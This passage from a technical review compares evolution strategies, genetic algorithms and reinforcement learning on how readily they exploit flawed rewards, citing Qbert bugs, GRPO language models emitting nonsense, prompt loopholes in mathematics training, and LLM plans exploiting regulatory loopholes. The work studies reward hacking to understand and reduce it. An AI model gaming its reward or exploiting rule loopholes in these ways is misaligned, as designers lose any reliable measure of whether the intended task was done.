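The last row is a weaker match for two reasons. The humanoid's training method, PPGA, combines a policy gradient with a search for varied behaviour that comes from evolutionary computation, so it belongs in both columns. It is also debatable whether either result is an exploit. The six-legged robot's researchers wanted the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. In one combination, no foot touched the ground at all, and the robot achieved this by walking on its elbows.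 Lehman and colleagues therefore class the gait as a valid but unexpected solution, while Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit.

### Why the anecdotes don't give a rate

Of the 52 entries in Krakovna's list that run alphabetically from "Aircraft landing" to "Soccer", 21 involve evolutionary search, about 25 involve reinforcement learning, and the rest involve other methods, such as CycleGAN. The counts for the first two are about equal, but they are little evidence of which method is more prone to exploits.

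One problem is that 12 of the 21 evolutionary entries credit Lehman and colleagues' collection, so more than half depend on one call for anecdotes in one field. The entries also differ in how many exploits they cover. Sims's creatures have three entries, for falling over, clapping their body parts together and twitching, whereas a single entry covers four different exploits from the hide-and-seek experiment. At least two of the evolutionary entries describe artificial-life simulations with no explicit score. In one, creatures ate their own offspring because giving birth used no energy, which is a flaw in the simulated world rather than in a fitness function.

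Even a perfect list would lack a denominator. The expected number of entries for a method is

runs × P(a run finds an exploit) × P(the exploit reaches the list).

The question is how often each method finds exploits per run, but we don't know how many runs each field carried out or how likely an exploit was to be listed. If reinforcement-learning researchers carried out ten times as many runs as evolution researchers, and exploits from both fields were equally likely to be listed, then the 21 entries for evolution and 25 for reinforcement learning would mean that evolution found exploits 8.4 times as often per run. If exploits from evolution were also ten times as likely to be listed, that figure would fall to 0.84. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody counts the runs that contain no exploit.

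Reporting is incomplete. Experimenters leave out failures they have fixed, and Lehman and colleagues add that many scientists consider surprise too subjective to report and that the surprising behaviour usually has little to do with the research question. They suggest surveying practitioners about how often they encounter surprises. A survey would help, but it would still depend on memory, and not every surprise is an exploit.

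Selection also affects which kinds of story appear. All five evolutionary anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way* include an exploit. Its reinforcement-learning anecdotes include legitimate successes, such as an unexpected move by the program AlphaGo that surprised professional Go players in 2016. Lehman and Clune had already covered evolution's legitimate surprises in the earlier collection, so the 100% exploit rate among these five anecdotes shouldn't be taken literally.

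The two methods also faced different problems. Five of the 21 evolutionary entries on Krakovna's list come from work by Sims, Krcah and Cheney, in which evolution could change the body. At least nine of the 21 date from before 2010, compared with about three of the reinforcement learning entries. Early experimenters often wrote their own simulators, which probably had more bugs than an engine that thousands of people use. Homemade simulators can't explain every case, though. In NERO, a video game whose characters evolved as people played, the characters learned to wiggle up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in Torque, an existing game engine.

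Dharna and colleagues report two cases in which every run used reinforcement learning, yet the exploit appeared in only some of them. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Earlier learning methods mostly failed. Martin Klissarov and colleagues added a reward for what a language model judged to be progress, and the success rate rose to 40%, but the successful agents had hardly left the first level. They hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made them hallucinate, so nearby monsters kept changing their appearance. When one happened to look like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success.

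The exploit was already there, but earlier methods hadn't found it. The researchers suspect that the extra reward led their agent to explore more thoroughly. So finding the exploit seems to depend more on how well an agent explores than on which family of algorithms it belongs to.

The other case comes from Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making tools. Researchers at OpenAI trained a network to imitate human players and then improved it by reinforcement learning. The reward function counted an item as obtained if the agent clicked on it in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, even though the agent couldn't use the item. Agents that started from the original imitation network learned this trick and never made a pickaxe, but agents that started from a version trained further on the first few minutes of play did not learn it. The researchers think the second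 version was less likely to learn the trick because it was already good at making real tools.

If the starting network can determine whether an exploit appears, a comparison of evolution with reinforcement learning has to start both methods from the same network. The older evolutionary experiments started from random candidates, so they can't be compared with these agents.

### The Qbert experiment

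The closest comparison in games is between two evolution strategies (ES). Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained both on eight Atari games, three times per game. One was their simple ES, a canonical method from the 1970s that averages the best 50 of 798 perturbed networks. The other was their own version of the more gradient-like ES of Salimans and colleagues, which uses all 798. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours. They then tested each trained network in 30 games, taking no action for up to 30 steps at the start to vary the conditions.

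In Qbert, the player hops between the platforms of a pyramid while avoiding enemies. The table lists the runs' average scores from best to worst, ranked separately at each stage, so a row doesn't necessarily follow the same run. The two stages correspond to one hour and five hours of training on 800 processors.

| Rank | Canonical ES, 1 hour | Canonical ES, 5 hours | Gradient-like ES, 1 hour | Gradient-like ES, 5 hours |
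|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,000 | 263,242 | 8,275 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 6,625 | 16,673 | 1,400 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,850 | 5,137 | 1,250 | 4,300 |

The score of 263,242, compared with a previous best of about 24,000 by a learning program, came from a bug. The player finished the first level and then jumped between platforms in an apparently random way. The game didn't move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the player received close to a million points before the time limit. Neither the researchers nor, according to Lehman and colleagues, the game's original developers knew about this bug.

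The same network triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 test games and scored poorly in the other 22. The standard deviation was 433,050, consistent with eight scores of roughly 970,000 to 980,000 and 22 low ones. By contrast, the best network from the gradient-like ES scored exactly 12,775 in all 30 games. The exploit was therefore sensitive to the starting conditions, which the average score does not show.

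The canonical ES found a second exploit in Qbert. The player waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the player lost a life by jumping but earned enough points from the kill to win it back, so it could repeat this forever. In Lehman and colleagues' version, a known bug stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. The two accounts differ on whether the player exploited a bug or made clever use of the rules, even though Chrabaszcz and his co-author Frank Hutter also contributed to the second. Older anecdotes passed between researchers by word of mouth, so their details are probably even less reliable.

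The canonical ES might find such bugs more easily because its best perturbed network gets about 8% of the total weight in an update. In the gradient-like ES, the weights rise steadily with rank across all 798 networks, so the best one gets about 0.25%. A single lucky game therefore has about 30 times as large a share of the canonical update. The two methods also choose step lengths differently, which could reduce or increase the effect of that larger share, and the experiment didn't separate these factors.

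The evidence that the canonical ES is more likely than the gradient-like ES to find the bug is extremely weak. Only one of the six runs found it, and if the two methods were equally likely to do so, that run would be a canonical ES run half the time. Even if each run of the gradient-like ES had a 50% chance of finding the bug, all three would miss it one time in eight. Across the eight games, the canonical ES did significantly better in 9 of the 24 paired comparisons and significantly worse in 7. In Seaquest and Enduro, most runs of both methods got stuck on similar mediocre strategies.

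A test with reasonable statistical power would need many more runs. Suppose one method finds an exploit in a third of its runs and another finds it in a tenth. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 50 runs of each method. At 4,000 processor-hours per run, that is around 400,000 processor-hours for one game. The computing time required explains much of why the subject depends on anecdotes.

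A more basic limitation is that the experiment included no reinforcement-learning run to compare with evolution. Many reinforcement learners had played Qbert without finding the bug, but the earlier record of 24,000 may not be a fair comparison because the fitness functions may have differed. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't clip rewards, and they let each training game continue after the player lost a life so that strategies could extend over several lives. A learner whose training game ends at the first death can't learn to gain points by dying repeatedly.

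Reinforcement learning agents have found similar loops in other Atari games. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes an agent that stayed on the first floor in Elevator Action and killed the first enemy over and over for a small reward. It also describes how Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm, used a particular sequence of actions in Montezuma's Revenge to keep the player in the treasure room, where it could collect points without limit instead of moving on to the next level. This bug is almost the same as the one in Qbert. But Go-Explore isn't a pure example of gradient-based learning. It keeps an archive of promising situations and explores from them, which gives it something in common with evolutionary search.

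Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found similar strategies from the two families in Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock down a brick wall. The best ES player made a hole at one side and sent the ball through it to score rapidly, much as the best reinforcement learners do. This is a legitimate way to play, but it supports the view that a game's layout often determines the strategy more than the optimiser does.

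### Noise and transferability

Experimenters usually change the fitness function or the simulator after they notice an exploit. Krcah's second attempt shows the weakness of this approach. Researchers in evolutionary robotics had a strong incentive to look for a more general solution, because a controller that exploits a simulator will fail on a real robot.

Nick Jakobi's answer was to add noise to the simulation. The experimenter randomly varies any unreliable feature of the simulator from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on that feature then fails in some trials, while one that works without it keeps its score.

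Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved neural networks that had to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The experiment had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of what had last been right. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

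Noise works less well against an exploit with a very high score. If an exploit scores r times as much as honest behaviour when it works, and zero when it fails, its average is higher if it works in more than 1/r of trials. The Qbert bug scored about 76 times as much as the gradient-like ES did at its best, so it needed to work in only 1.3% of games, and it worked in 27%. Scoring each network by its median over many games would have removed the advantage, because the exploit would then have had to work in about half of them. But that requires many games per network, and each perturbed network played only one during training.

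Candidates can also adapt to the noise. Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to replicate faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test did not measure their true speed.

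Ofria then randomised the inputs to match the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms began to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism as soon as it was about to replicate faster than its ancestors.

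Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux took a different approach. Their search scores each controller on two objectives, its performance in simulation and its transferability, which is how closely its simulated behaviour is likely to match its behaviour on the real robot. The search estimates transferability from a small number of tests on the robot. A controller that vibrates through the floor of the simulator would score highly on performance but badly on transferability.

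This works for bugs in a simulator, but not for a mistake in what the designer asked for. Sims's falling creatures would have transferred to reality quite well, because a tall, rigid machine falls over there just as it does in simulation.

Evolving directly on real hardware doesn't prevent exploits, because circuits can make use of their surroundings. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, on a board they had deliberately left without capacitors. The fitness function rewarded any strong output that looked steady over a two-millisecond sampling period. As Dharna and colleagues recount, some circuits earned nearly perfect scores by acting as radio receivers, using the board's tracks as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. In an earlier experiment by Adrian Thompson, evolution produced a circuit that told two frequencies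 apart perfectly, but only on one particular chip at the laboratory's temperature.

Both remedies can also be used with reinforcement learning, because they change the trials or the score, not the search method. If an evolutionary experiment uses a noisy simulator and a policy gradient uses a fixed one, evolution may produce fewer exploits only because of the simulator. A fair test would have to give both methods the same noise in the environment, in addition to whatever noise each uses to explore.

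## Which method exploits more when both fine-tune a language model?

Language models allow a closer comparison than robots or games, because both methods can start from the same network and work on the same reward. Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy (ES) with GRPO, a gradient-based method, this way and found that GRPO sometimes hacked the reward, while the ES never did.

### The conciseness experiment

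They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, to give shorter answers. Each prompt came with a shortest acceptable answer, and the reward was

R = −| length of the answer − length of the shortest answer |,

counted in characters. Training used only two prompts. One was the sum 3 + 5, with the answer "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the answer "No". (The premises imply "Yes", but the reward depends only on length, so the slip costs a logical model one character.)

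Since the reward ignores meaning, "7" and "#" earn as much as "8". The designers wanted answers that were short and still correct, so any other string of the right length is an exploit. Qiu and colleagues used a narrower test, counting a model as hacking if its answers were short but contained nonsensical symbols rather than words. One of their eight evaluation prompts asks for the capital of France, and "Milan" would get the full reward there without counting as hacking. They didn't score correctness directly, and used the KL divergence from the starting model as a stand-in for preserved abilities.

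The ES scored 30 perturbed models per iteration and had no KL penalty. Each perturbed model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the only randomness came from perturbing the weights. GRPO sampled groups of 30 answers, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and eleven KL penalty coefficients from 0 to 1. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 iterations with different random seeds. If each iteration used both prompts, a run scored 60,000 answers.

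The table gives the results on the evaluation prompts for the settings that averaged a reward above 0.85. Qiu and colleagues rescaled the reward so that 1 means a perfect length and 0 means an error of 2,000 characters. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Setting | Mean reward | Mean KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | sometimes |
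| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | sometimes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

With the larger σ, the ES had the highest reward in the table, so poor optimisation doesn't explain why it avoided hacking. It also stayed closer to the starting model than GRPO did at a similar reward. The ES therefore does better than GRPO whether the comparison holds reward or KL divergence roughly equal.

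The averages for GRPO are harder to interpret because Qiu and colleagues excluded the models that hacked the reward. The top two rows therefore cover only the remaining runs, and the excluded models may have scored higher or lower. The exclusion might also explain why the KL divergence is lower with no penalty than with a penalty of 0.0167, even though a penalty should lower it, but standard deviations this large could produce that difference by chance.

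Neither method's average reward reached the maximum, so a longer run could still have gained reward from an exploit. A score of 0.919 on the rescaled range means that answers missed the ideal length by about 160 characters on average. The most common reward under the ES was close to 1, so a minority of long answers probably accounts for most of the shortfall.

### How strong is the evidence?

The two ES settings in the table had eight runs between them, and none hacked. That result is compatible with a true hacking rate as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. The GRPO settings that "sometimes" hacked also had eight runs between them, but the number that hacked isn't given. The difference from ES would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if at least five of those eight runs hacked.

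This experiment also can't show whether an ES that ignores an exploit with no extra reward would adopt one that scores higher than honest behaviour. The shortest acceptable answer already gets the maximum reward, so nonsense can tie with it but never beat it. The bug in Qbert, by contrast, gave far more points than normal play.

The methods also decode differently, since GRPO samples its answers and the ES used greedy decoding. Suppose the model gives a nonsense answer once in a thousand attempts. GRPO would sample it about 60 times in 60,000 answers, even if training never made it more common. With greedy decoding, the ES would produce that answer only if a perturbation made it the most probable one. An ES can also score sampled answers, and that version might have produced the nonsense more often. Part of the difference in exploitation may therefore come from greedy decoding rather than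 evolution.

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless describe ES as "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than gradient-based methods. They cite the humanoid test of Lehman and colleagues, but that test didn't measure exploitation. The conciseness experiment is reasonable evidence that, on this reward, this ES is safer than GRPO with little or no penalty. But one reward and one kind of hack are far too little evidence that the difference is inherent, especially since a modest penalty also stopped GRPO from hacking. The experiment also didn't test a genetic algorithm (GA), so it doesn't show that evolutionary search in general is less prone to exploits.

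### Neighbours in parameter space

One explanation Qiu and colleagues offer is that an ES optimises a whole distribution of models. They argue that the distribution is harder to hack because a single hacked model usually doesn't have good models around it. The spike calculation uses the same reasoning.

Their settings make it possible to work out how little one hacked model can do. Suppose that one of the 30 perturbed models finds an exploit and the other 29 tie. The ES standardises the scores, which gives the hacked model a score of √29, or 5.4. The step size α is half of σ, so its contribution to the update is

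(α/30) · 5.4 · ε = 0.09 σε.

The centre moves only 9% of the way towards the hacked model, which lies at a distance σε from it. If the exploit needs the full distance, the updated centre won't have it. The next round starts with 30 fresh perturbations, and the centre will reach the exploit only if similar perturbations keep scoring well. A GA would copy the hacked model whole, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a GA to resist the exploit.

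The calculation assumes that the exploit is fragile, which the experiment didn't test. A direct check would add noise of the size ES uses to both the hacked and the honest GRPO models, then compare how much of its reward each kind keeps. If the hacked models, which give nonsense answers, kept as large a share as the honest ones, the explanation would fail.

Some exploits are probably not fragile enough for this to work. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let it earn reward without solving them. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation, two methods meant to favour smoother or flatter regions of parameter space. They measured the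 true reward by evaluating the models with the loophole removed.

| Method | Best true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

Seeking flatter regions delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. Deng and colleagues' study is preliminary and didn't test an ES, and the flatness they sought isn't the same as a high average over large random perturbations. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that the exploit is always the sharper solution. Using a loophole in every prompt is a simple, general rule, and a network might carry it out robustly.

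Restricting the direction of the updates did work. Deng and colleagues first trained briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which the weights moved, and then confined reinforcement learning updates to those directions. True reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53. This method is nearly the opposite of an ES, which perturbs the weights in every direction. It also requires clean examples, which neither an ES nor GRPO needs.

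### One token at a time

The other explanation is that the two methods introduce randomness at different points. GRPO samples every token separately, so it has many chances to produce a single token that triggers a hack, such as a meaningless symbol. If such a symbol has a probability of one in a thousand at each step, a 100-token answer will contain at least one about 9.5% of the time. In an ES with greedy decoding, one random draw of the weights determines the whole answer.

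A stray symbol is rewarded only if the answer stops soon afterwards, so the chance of sampling the hack is lower than the chance of sampling the symbol. Even so, token sampling can easily reach nonsense of one or two tokens. An exploit that needs the same unusual choice many times in a row should be easier for evolutionary search to reach, because one perturbation of the model's weights can produce the whole sequence. The conciseness task tested only short exploits.

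The published results don't include a run of the ES with sampled answers, which would show how much of its advantage depends on greedy decoding. They also don't include a policy gradient that adds noise to the weights rather than to the tokens, which would be another test of the explanation.

Qiu and colleagues also give a more general hypothesis that covers both ideas. When a reward arrives only at the end of a long answer, small changes to the weights can make the reward jump up and down. Noise in the weights smooths out these jumps, but noise in the tokens doesn't necessarily do so. Token noise also makes the gradient estimate less reliable as answers get longer, which they think leads to hacking. They say direct evidence for this hypothesis is still missing. Their data show that the two methods behaved differently on this task, but none of the three explanations has been tested separately.

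### The KL penalty as a safeguard

GRPO stopped producing nonsense once the penalty reached 0.0167. To see what such a penalty can and can't do, suppose that training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the weight of the penalty. The best policy then has a simple form. Each output's probability is proportional to

π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is its probability in the starting model and r(x) its reward. So if an exploit earns Δ more than an honest answer, the odds of the exploit against the honest answer are

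(odds in the starting model) · e^(Δ/β).

If the starting model gives the honest answer 30% of the time and the exploit 0.1% of the time, the honest answer starts out 300 times as likely as the exploit. The two become equally likely when Δ/β is ln 300, or about 5.7.

| Penalty weight β | Extra reward at which the exploit draws level |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.0464 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 5.7 |

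In the conciseness task, the nonsense earns no extra reward, so Δ is zero and the odds stay at 1 to 300 for any positive β. In theory, even the smallest penalty should have prevented hacking. The model still hacked at a β of 0.01, so a real run doesn't always end at the theoretical optimum. One reason may be that GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group, which magnifies the reward relative to the penalty when the answers in a group score almost alike. At a standard deviation of 0.05, a β of 0.0167 has the same effect as a β of about 0.0008 without the division.

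The penalty is much less effective against an exploit that raises the reward a lot. Deng and colleagues used a β of 0.001, and the model learned the loophole, with its reward reaching about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. On a problem that the model couldn't solve, the loophole would raise the reward from 0 to 1 (Δ = 1), so the odds of using it would grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. A penalty this weak does almost nothing to prevent such an exploit if the starting model can produce it at all.

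Raising β suppresses rare honest solutions as well as rare exploits, because the formula treats them the same way. In the conciseness experiment, GRPO didn't reach the reward cut-off of 0.85 with any of the tested penalties above 0.0464. Its users therefore had to find a fairly narrow range of settings, whereas the ES avoided nonsense without a penalty, which is a practical advantage even if the ES isn't inherently safer. Some users deliberately train without a penalty. In the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a GRPO variant without a penalty did better than a version with a penalty of 0.001 on six of the seven models that Qiu and colleagues tried, though the two differed in other ways as well.

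An ES can use the same safeguard. It needs only a number for each perturbed model, so a designer can subtract a KL estimate from the score. A fairer test of the search methods would give both the same penalty and use a reward that is higher for the exploit than for doing the task as intended.

### Why 30 perturbations can be enough

Older evolution strategies used thousands of perturbations for networks of a few million parameters. With 30 perturbations and billions of parameters, almost none of an update lies along the gradient. *Hyper-ES* (2026) therefore concludes that searching a large language model's parameters directly is "ineffective and unstable", and that an evolution strategy should search a much smaller space.

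Dailey and colleagues accept the geometry but explain why it needn't matter. They split each update into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. On a locally linear score with d parameters and N perturbations, their typical sizes are

along the gradient: α

sideways: α √((d − 1)/N).

For seven billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the model moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit in the useful direction. Increasing N doesn't lengthen the useful part. It only reduces the sideways movement, and that does harm only where the score curves downwards. The expected cost of the sideways movement is

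(α²/2N) · tr Q,

where tr Q is the total downward curvature. Once N is large enough to make this cost small, more perturbations add almost nothing. On a small Sudoku task with a seven-billion-parameter model, the improvement per step stopped growing at around 30 perturbations.

The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how much damage the sideways movement does. *Hyper-ES* overstates the problem when it calls the method ineffective, since several groups have trained models successfully with about 30 perturbations. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that larger models need fewer perturbations. After 300 updates on school mathematics problems, the reward with 16 perturbations was 0.035 lower than with 64 for a model of half a billion parameters, but only 0.003 lower for one of three billion. Small populations may work only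 because fine-tuning starts from a capable model, since *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that training a language model from scratch requires large populations.

When Dailey and colleagues moved the model only towards the best of the 30 perturbations, with the step reduced to the usual size, it improved less than with the full weighted average. An ES of this kind adds up small differences over many rounds, whereas a GA selects individual models that happen to score well. The ES is therefore more likely to learn an exploit that raises fitness slightly at every step than one that a single perturbed model finds by chance.

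Reward design can matter as much as population size. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) studied rewards that count only right and wrong answers. They tested perturbations in opposite pairs, θ + σε and θ − σε, and used the difference between their scores. A pair gives no information when both members answer the same number of questions correctly. This happened to 19% of pairs for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and batches of 16 questions, so with two pairs per round, neither pair gave information in only about 4% of rounds. Yet training with two pairs collapsed towards zero accuracy.

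The cause was standardisation. With two pairs, it turns any difference between their scores into +1 and −1, so an accidental gap of one question moves the model as far as a real improvement. When Cho and Han switched standardisation off, the same model's accuracy rose to about 55%. Ba and colleagues found that standardisation helped in their runs, but they used larger populations, where it partly preserves the relative sizes of the scores. For the same reason, when the population is very small, an exploit that gains one extra question could move the model as far as one that gains ten. GRPO has a similar weakness in groups where the honest answers tie.

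### Drift and forgetting

Qiu and colleagues cited low KL divergence as one argument for ES, but later work complicates that argument. Hoy and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks in sequence and left out GRPO's KL penalty, so neither method had one. After the first task, Countdown, ES had moved the model's answers on that task less than GRPO had, with a KL divergence of 0.21 against 0.38. On other tasks the order reversed. Training on mathematics shifted the answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the KL advantage of ES is not universal.

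The sideways movement may explain this. It doesn't lower the score on the training task, but it can still hurt performance on other tasks, which the score doesn't measure. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under the ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. The damage was not general, since the ES gained 2.2 points on a test of following instructions, while GRPO lost 1.3.

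In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a clearer decline. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Under the ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 iterations, the ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

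However, a large change in the weights doesn't by itself prove harm. Ba and colleagues also found that the ES moved the weights further, by a factor of 41 to 44, but it mostly preserved performance on tasks outside the training set. When they reset the smaller changes to zero, removing more than three-quarters of the updates, performance on the target task stayed broadly stable. They attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw to overfitting on a small training set. Hoy and colleagues also trained on only 200 examples per task, so the same explanation could cover part of their result. The conciseness experiment used only two training prompts, which left it far more exposed to overfitting than either of those studies.

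Forgetting earns no reward, so it isn't an exploit, but it can still be a loss on the intended objective if the designer expected the model to keep its other abilities. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned with an ES is less likely to lose the starting model's ethical guardrails. The off-task drift is a reason to doubt this, because a reward for short answers doesn't penalize changes that weaken the guardrails without affecting answer length.

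### Does a broader range of answers help?

GRPO tends to concentrate probability on a few successful ways of answering. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Ba and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on harder mathematics, using the same amount of computation for GRPO and an evolution strategy (ES). Average accuracy with a single answer rose from 47.7% to 49.9% with the ES and to 52.9% with GRPO. With 32 answers, average pass@k rose from 77.4% to 78.9% with the ES and to 78.0% with GRPO. In their easier setting, GRPO scored below the starting model at both 16 and 32 answers in 15 of 18 comparisons.

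Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one set of comparisons on three mathematics tests, the ES model failed to solve 24 problems that the starting model had answered correctly, and the reinforcement-learning model failed to solve 106. On more than a quarter of those 106, the reinforcement-learning model gave almost the same wrong answer every time. The two methods weren't closely matched, because the reinforcement-learning model was a public model trained by another group. Hayes and colleagues also work in the same laboratory as Qiu and colleagues. Ba and colleagues, who work elsewhere, provide the stronger evidence.

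These studies measured correct answers, not hacking, but their results suggest a qualification. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, the ES gained less single-answer accuracy for the same computation. If the reward had contained an exploit, the ES might have taken longer to find it because it optimised more slowly, which would have made it look safer at equal computation than at equal reward. The conciseness experiment doesn't have this problem.

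A method that preserves the starting model's rare correct answers will probably preserve its rare exploits too. An ES could therefore produce less hacking during training and still leave more exploits for best-of-n sampling to select.

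## Which finds more loopholes when a language model proposes the candidates?

Qiu and colleagues evolved a language model's weights. LLM-guided evolution instead evolves something the model writes, such as a program or a plan, and keeps the weights fixed. To produce a mutation, the model reads some of the better candidates so far and writes a new one.

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, describe a typical system, built at the company Sakana AI. Its candidates are small programs for graphics processors, and it scores them on speed. A run starts with an archive that holds one working program, and each generation then has four steps:

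1. The system writes a prompt that contains up to five correct programs from the archive, ordered from slowest to fastest.
2. Several language models write eight new programs between them.
3. Language-model checkers look for likely errors, and the four best-rated programs go on to the hardware.
4. The hardware tests and times those four, and the results join the archive.

After the last generation, the system returns the fastest program in the archive. Selection happens when the system chooses examples for the prompt, and the archive keeps good programs, as elitism would.

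If this kind of evolution finds an exploit, it stores the exploit as text in the archive and leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning stores an exploit in the weights, so the model becomes more likely to write it, perhaps on other tasks too.

### Mutations that are informed guesses

A mathematician who used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, said that it had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". Random edits would have to define a new type of list, change how that type reports its length, and return an object of that type. None of these edits raises the score without the others. If each appeared independently in one child in a thousand, one child in a billion would have all three. A language model that knows the programming language can write all three at once.

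A language model can write a whole exploit at once, so a gap in the score that would stop small random mutations offers little protection. The probability that the model writes the exploit when given the prompt matters more. Evolution, reinforcement learning and best-of-n all start with the same probability if they start with the same model and prompt.

Once a rare exploit appears in a candidate, LLM-guided evolution can probably spread it faster within one task than a policy gradient can, although nobody seems to have measured this directly. In Lange and colleagues' system, an exploit that makes a program look very fast can appear in the next prompt as the best example so far. The model may then copy it nearly every time, even if it would otherwise have written it once in a thousand attempts. A policy gradient raises the exploit's probability step by step, and slowly while the exploit is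 rare.

### Loopholes in 72 simulated rule systems

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) made the best comparison so far in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, giving both methods the same model and the same number of attempts. They built 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes. Another 20 are synthetic, with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell the synthetic ones in invented worlds.

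In each environment, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules and scoring criteria and writes a plan to earn as many points as possible. The model isn't prompted to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, works out the plan's actions, their consequences under the environment's hidden dynamics, and how many points the plan earns. Whenever a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the system adds a patch to the rules, and later plans that violate the patch earn nothing.

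Each method could generate 60 plans per environment. Best-of-n generated them all in one pass, without showing the model any patches. Reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO, generated six plans in each of ten rounds and updated the weights after each round. The evolutionary method, EvoPrompt, started with a population of best-of-n plans. It then repeatedly chose two parents, favoring high scorers, and had the model combine them and alter the result. It kept only the top scorers in the population. A fourth method, iterative prompting, showed the model the growing list of patches, as reinforcement learning did, but left the weights unchanged.

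The table shows recall, the percentage of known loopholes that at least one plan exploited.

| Method | Historical rules | Synthetic rules | Fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Evolution (EvoPrompt) | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the historical rules, tied with evolution on the synthetic ones and found fewer than evolution on the fictional ones. The historical percentages are consistent with a total of 320 known loopholes, ten per environment. If that total is right, reinforcement learning found 196, best-of-n 172 and evolution 171.

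Evolution did about as well as best-of-n on the historical and fictional rules, so whatever it carried over between generations didn't help there. This is partly because its first population came from best-of-n. On the synthetic rules, evolution scored 8 points higher. Reinforcement learning scored about 8 points higher than best-of-n on both the historical and the synthetic rules but 8.5 points lower on the fictional ones.

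Liu and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to how the loopholes are distributed. Real regulations contain several interacting weaknesses, so a method benefits from adapting further after a patch. The planted loopholes are concentrated in one place, so there is less left to find once a plan has exploited it. This could explain a tie, but not why reinforcement learning did worse than best-of-n.

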